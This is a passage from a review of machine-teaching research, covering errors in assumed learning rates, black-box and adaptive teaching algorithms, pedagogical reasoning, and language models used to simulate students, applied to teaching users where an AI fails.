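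Mistakes about the learning rate have no such limit. Suppose the learner considers two rules equally likely, the right one and one that is wrong in 40 percent of cases. Every example the teacher shows contradicts the wrong rule, and the teacher wants the learner's error to be at most 1 percent. The learner's true learning rate is 0.5.

| Rate the teacher assumes | Examples shown | Learner's error afterward |
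|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | Almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8% |

The error is larger if the learner starts out doubting the right rule. When the learner initially gives that rule a probability of only 1 percent, the teacher who assumes a rate of 0.9 stops after four examples and leaves an error of 34 percent. Devidze and colleagues prove that any mistake about the rate, however small, leaves an error of at least 50 percent on some tasks.

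In their simulations, stopping at the wrong time did more harm than choosing the wrong examples. They therefore suggest that the teacher measure the learner's progress during the lesson instead of calculating it. Singla and colleagues had found that STRICT worked well even with the wrong α. This may be because a contradicted rule in STRICT always loses at least half its weight, so even the slowest learner makes steady progress.

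A teacher may also be slightly wrong about which cases are similar. Devidze and colleagues prove that the harm is limited if small shifts in an example's features rarely change how a rule labels it. With a learning rate of 0.5, each changed label can double the limit on the error. They tested this on simulated learners with the 160 butterfly and moth images from Singla and colleagues' study. Teaching still worked when they shifted the images at random, or when the teacher knew the correct labels for only half of them.

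However, random shifts are a mild form of this mistake. When people sorted an AI's failures by type of question and the teacher sorted them by topic, the teacher's measure of similarity was completely different from theirs.

### Asking the learner

*Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (2018) shows how much a teacher can gain by asking questions. It studies a learner who estimates an average. If the learner's estimate starts at 0 with the weight of one observation, the teacher can move it to 10 by showing the number 20. If the starting estimate has the weight of four observations, the same example moves it only to 4. A teacher who doesn't know the weight can show 10 repeatedly, and the estimate will get closer to 10 without ever reaching it. But if the teacher shows 20, asks for the new estimate and hears "4", the teacher can work out the weight and finish the lesson by showing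 40.

In *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu and colleagues, 2018), the teacher knows how the learner learns but has to set exams to estimate what it currently believes. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) assumes much less. The teacher knows neither the hypothesis space nor how the learner picks a rule from it, only that the learner always agrees with the examples shown so far.

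Without asking the learner questions, such a teacher may have to show every case. For example, each user of the AI that never fails on any of 11 topics might suspect it of failing on one particular topic. Seeing one success on that topic would reassure the user, but a teacher who doesn't know the topic has to show all 11. Showing cases near the decision boundary doesn't solve the problem, because the features the learner uses determine which cases are near it.

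If the teacher can ask questions, Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm teaches the learner as follows, where m is the number of cases:

1. Give each case a weight of 1/m and a random threshold.
2. Have the learner label all m cases, and stop if every label is right.
3. Double the weights of the cases the learner got wrong, and repeat until those weights add up to at least 1.
4. Show the learner each case whose weight has passed its threshold for the first time, then go back to step 2.

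Cases that the learner keeps getting wrong therefore soon become examples. The thresholds come from an exponential distribution with rate ln(N/δ), where N is the number of rules in the hypothesis space and δ is the chance of failure the teacher will accept. Let t be the size of the smallest teaching set. The expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t · log₂(2m)) · ln(N/δ)

The proof uses the fact that the smallest teaching set must include at least one case that the learner just got wrong, since otherwise it wouldn't exclude the learner's current rule. Each doubling step therefore doubles the weight of at least one of the t cases in that set. A weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, so it can double at most log₂(2m) times, and there can be at most t log₂(2m) doubling steps. Each step adds at most 1 to the sum of all the weights, so the sum is also bounded, and this limits how many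 cases can pass their thresholds.

With 1,000 cases, 1,000 rules, a smallest teaching set of two and a 5 percent chance of failure, the limit is about 227 examples. The algorithm often needs far fewer. In one test, a program trained on 19 examples was nearly as accurate as one trained on all 4,000.

The questions are a bigger problem for people than the examples. In the case with 1,000 rules, the learner might have to label 1,000 cases in each of 21 rounds, which would take 58 hours at ten seconds per answer. Dasgupta and colleagues say their algorithm is better suited to teaching machines than people. They also prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the hypothesis space must ask about or show every case.

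In another version, the teacher asks about each case only once, and the learner can answer "unsure". The teacher then shows only the cases the learner was unsure about. This works because the modeled learner is unsure whenever its remaining rules disagree, and one of those rules is always right, so it is never sure of a wrong answer. People are often sure of wrong answers, and this teacher would never correct them. A person may also be unable to learn the right rule. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) examine this possibility in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*.

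### When adapting helps

Knowing what the learner currently believes doesn't always shorten a lesson. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) prove in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that the best lesson prepared in advance is as short as the best adaptive one for Goldman and Kearns's consistent learner and for a learner who ranks all the rules in a fixed order.

Adapting the lesson along the way can help only if the learner's next rule depends on the current one, as it does for someone who changes their mind as little as possible. There must also be ties, where the learner could move to any of several rules. Without ties, the teacher could predict every step and plan the whole lesson beforehand.

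Chen and colleagues tested whether people change their minds this way. They showed 215 people a grid with some green and blue cells and asked them to draw one or two rectangles that contained all the green cells and none of the blue ones. The colored cells then changed, and people adjusted their drawing. Of the people who needed two rectangles at first, 89 percent kept two when one would have been enough. People also preferred small adjustments, although the program may have encouraged this by letting them drag the edges of their earlier rectangles.

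This makes it hardest to teach someone who believes there are two rectangles when there is only one. A user who thinks an AI has two separate error regions when it has a single larger one is in a similar position. The adaptive teacher first shows examples that get rid of one rectangle, then corrects the position of the other. Cicalese and colleagues also prove that a teacher who doesn't know the hypothesis space can do better if the learner moves to nearby rules.

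In a second experiment with 200 people, the adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than random selection or a greedy teacher that excluded as many rules as possible. The gain was largest when people had to go from two rectangles to one. But the adaptive teacher also had a better learner model, because the greedy teacher ignored people's preference for small changes. Chen and colleagues had designed a fixed lesson that accounted for this preference, but left it out of the experiment because it could fail with people who didn't follow the model exactly. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of the better model.

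### Adapting to people's answers

The teacher in *Becoming the Expert* shows an image, waits for the student to guess the category, and then gives the correct answer. It assumes that the student would label similar images the same way, so a wrong guess also raises the predicted error on similar images. It then picks the image that would most reduce the student's predicted errors if the student labeled it correctly.

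The experiment taught people to recognize Chinese characters, butterflies, leaves and seabed species. Each combination of images and teaching method had 25 to 35 people, and each person saw 9 to 15 teaching images. The table shows average test scores and how each method compares with the adaptive teacher.

| Teaching method | Test score | p-value against the adaptive teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 73% | |
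| Random images | 67% | 0.014 |
| Image the student is most wrong about | 66% | 0.003 |
| Same method, planned in advance | 64% | < 0.0001 |
| Most central image of each category | 58% | < 0.0001 |

The lesson planned in advance used the same learner model as the adaptive one but assumed that the student would get every answer right. The nine-point difference is therefore good evidence that responding to people's answers helped. However, everyone taught with the planned lesson saw the same sequence of images for each set, so some of the difference could be due to an unlucky sequence. Mac Aodha and colleagues' first experiment with Chinese characters had the same weakness.

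In the leaf task, the adaptive teacher did no better than random selection. Each category was a genus containing several species that looked different, but people tended to assume that all leaves in a category looked alike, and they often focused on one species. The teacher could track their answers but didn't account for this assumption.

These questions add little time, because the student guesses the label of an image the teacher would show anyway. Separate questions would make the lesson longer. In early trials with more than 40 teaching images, or with tests during the lesson, people became bored and frustrated, and some dropped out. The robot lessons that added test questions and extra demonstrations did reduce people's errors, but they covered only two small grid worlds.

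Answers are also noisy. Suppose a user who has learned a lesson correctly predicts 95 percent of the time whether the AI will be right, while one who hasn't learned it guesses. If the teacher initially considers both equally likely, one correct prediction raises the probability that the user has learned the lesson to only 66 percent. Five correct predictions in a row raise it to 96 percent. Checking all ten regions in the traffic light task this thoroughly would take 50 questions.

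### Why the teacher chose an example

People who know that someone chose the examples for them may also think about why. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two formulas:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The teacher favors examples d that lead the learner to the right rule h, and α determines how strongly. The learner considers, for each rule, how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose those examples if that rule were true. Each formula depends on the other, so they can be solved by starting with random examples and applying the formulas in turn until the results stop changing. Yang and colleagues' Bayesian Teaching uses a version of the first formula, but it assumes the learner doesn't consider how the teacher chooses examples.

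For example, suppose an AI fails either on flowers only or on both flowers and trees, and a user thinks these are equally likely. The user then sees an example of the AI failing on a flower. If the example was chosen at random from the AI's failures, the probability that the AI fails only on flowers rises to 67 percent, because an AI that also failed on trees would have produced a tree failure half the time. If a teacher chose the example, the user can reason that a teacher who wanted to warn about trees would probably have shown a tree. With α = 1, this reasoning raises the probability to 80 percent, and repeating it moves the probability toward 100 percent.

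Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 73 students in a game about finding a hidden rectangle. Students who acted as teachers placed points inside the rectangle mostly near its corners and points outside it close to its edges. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but students who picked the points themselves did not. These two groups also saw different points, so the difference in their rectangles may not be due to their beliefs alone.

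This kind of reasoning can mislead people if the teacher had another purpose. IntegrAI, for example, would leave trees out of a lesson if people already distrusted the AI on them. A user who assumes the lesson covers every weakness could conclude that the AI handles trees well and start relying on it for them. The teacher could prevent this by saying that the lesson leaves out weaknesses most people already know about.

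In a study by Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), teaching helped children learn what the teacher demonstrated but made them less likely to consider other possibilities. Stringham and colleagues' participants seem to have done the opposite and applied the lesson to topics it left out, so a teacher can't assume that users will treat an omission as information.

### Taking the examples as a random sample

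People may instead assume that the examples are typical of how the AI performs. Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 90 percent of the time, and gives this belief the weight of ten observations. The user then sees a lesson with five successes and five failures. Someone who treats these as a random sample will estimate the AI's accuracy as

(10 · 0.9 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 70 percent

The AI hasn't changed. The teacher included so many failures only to show where they occur.

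This mistake can do more harm than the lesson would have done good. Suppose the AI is always right on 80 percent of cases and right half the time on the rest, while the user working alone is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds. Before the lesson, the user always defers to the AI, and team accuracy is 90 percent. If the user learned to answer alone only the cases where the AI is unreliable, team accuracy would rise to 96 percent. But if the lesson leads the user to think the AI is right only 70 percent of the time on all cases, and the user stops deferring, team accuracy falls to 80 percent.

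A representative set of examples would avoid this, but it would take 50 examples on average to include five failures. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy is quicker. If the user in the example gives this statement the weight of 100 observations, their estimate after the lesson is about 87 percent instead of 70. The teacher could also explain that it deliberately picked equal numbers of successes and failures. Someone who understands this will ignore the proportion of failures and keep their estimate at 90 percent.

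Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 experiments don't show whether telling people the AI's overall accuracy works, because even the untaught participants saw it. A direct test would give two groups the same balanced examples, tell only one group the overall accuracy, and ask both to estimate it before and after the lesson. Asking for separate estimates on new cases inside and outside the error region would show whether participants had also learned where the AI fails.

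### Fitted and simulated learners

Like Patil and colleagues, a teacher can fit a model to people's answers instead of guessing how they learn. *Model Human Learners* (2025) reports that a computational model of learning predicted the main effects in several experiments comparing versions of a lesson. Such predictions are already useful for choosing between two lessons. The paper describes its result as the first evidence of its kind and a preliminary proof of concept.

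The best model of the learner may also change during a lesson. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a study in which people learned categories over several blocks of trials. In the early blocks, their choices better fit a prototype model, in which people compare a new case with a typical member of each category. Later, their choices were closer to the generalized context model, which relies on individual examples. Lessons about an AI often contain only about ten examples, so a model that fits experienced learners could be wrong for most of the lesson.

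Language models offer a cheaper way to try out lessons, if they can imitate students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had already answered. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The researchers also had GPT-5 make estimates while imitating weak, average or strong students. Averaging these with its original estimates raised its correlation to 0.47.

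The models were even less convincing when they had to answer the questions as weak students. Their accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT math questions fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent. Questions that are hard for people are also often easy for models. On a medical licensing exam, more than 90 percent of the models correctly answered 70 percent of the questions in the hardest third for students. More capable models will probably be no more likely to make students' mistakes naturally. Li and colleagues didn't show the models real students' errors or train them on student answers, and doing so might give better results.

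Simulated answers may be more useful alongside human ones. The review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which six language models' answers varied less than those of real students. Combining equal numbers of human and simulated answers still gave more accurate estimates of the questions' properties, such as difficulty.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, warn that a simulated student's fluent conversation can hide unrealistic errors and learning. They ask researchers to specify what the simulated student knows, what kinds of errors it makes, and how teaching changes it. A mathematical learner model requires much the same assumptions, so researchers who use a language model instead still have to make them.

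For lessons about an AI, researchers could test a simulated student by giving it the nine examples from Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment and asking it to write down the rules. Half of the real participants failed to find the right rules, so a simulated student that always wrote them correctly would not help researchers find lessons that people are likely to misunderstand.
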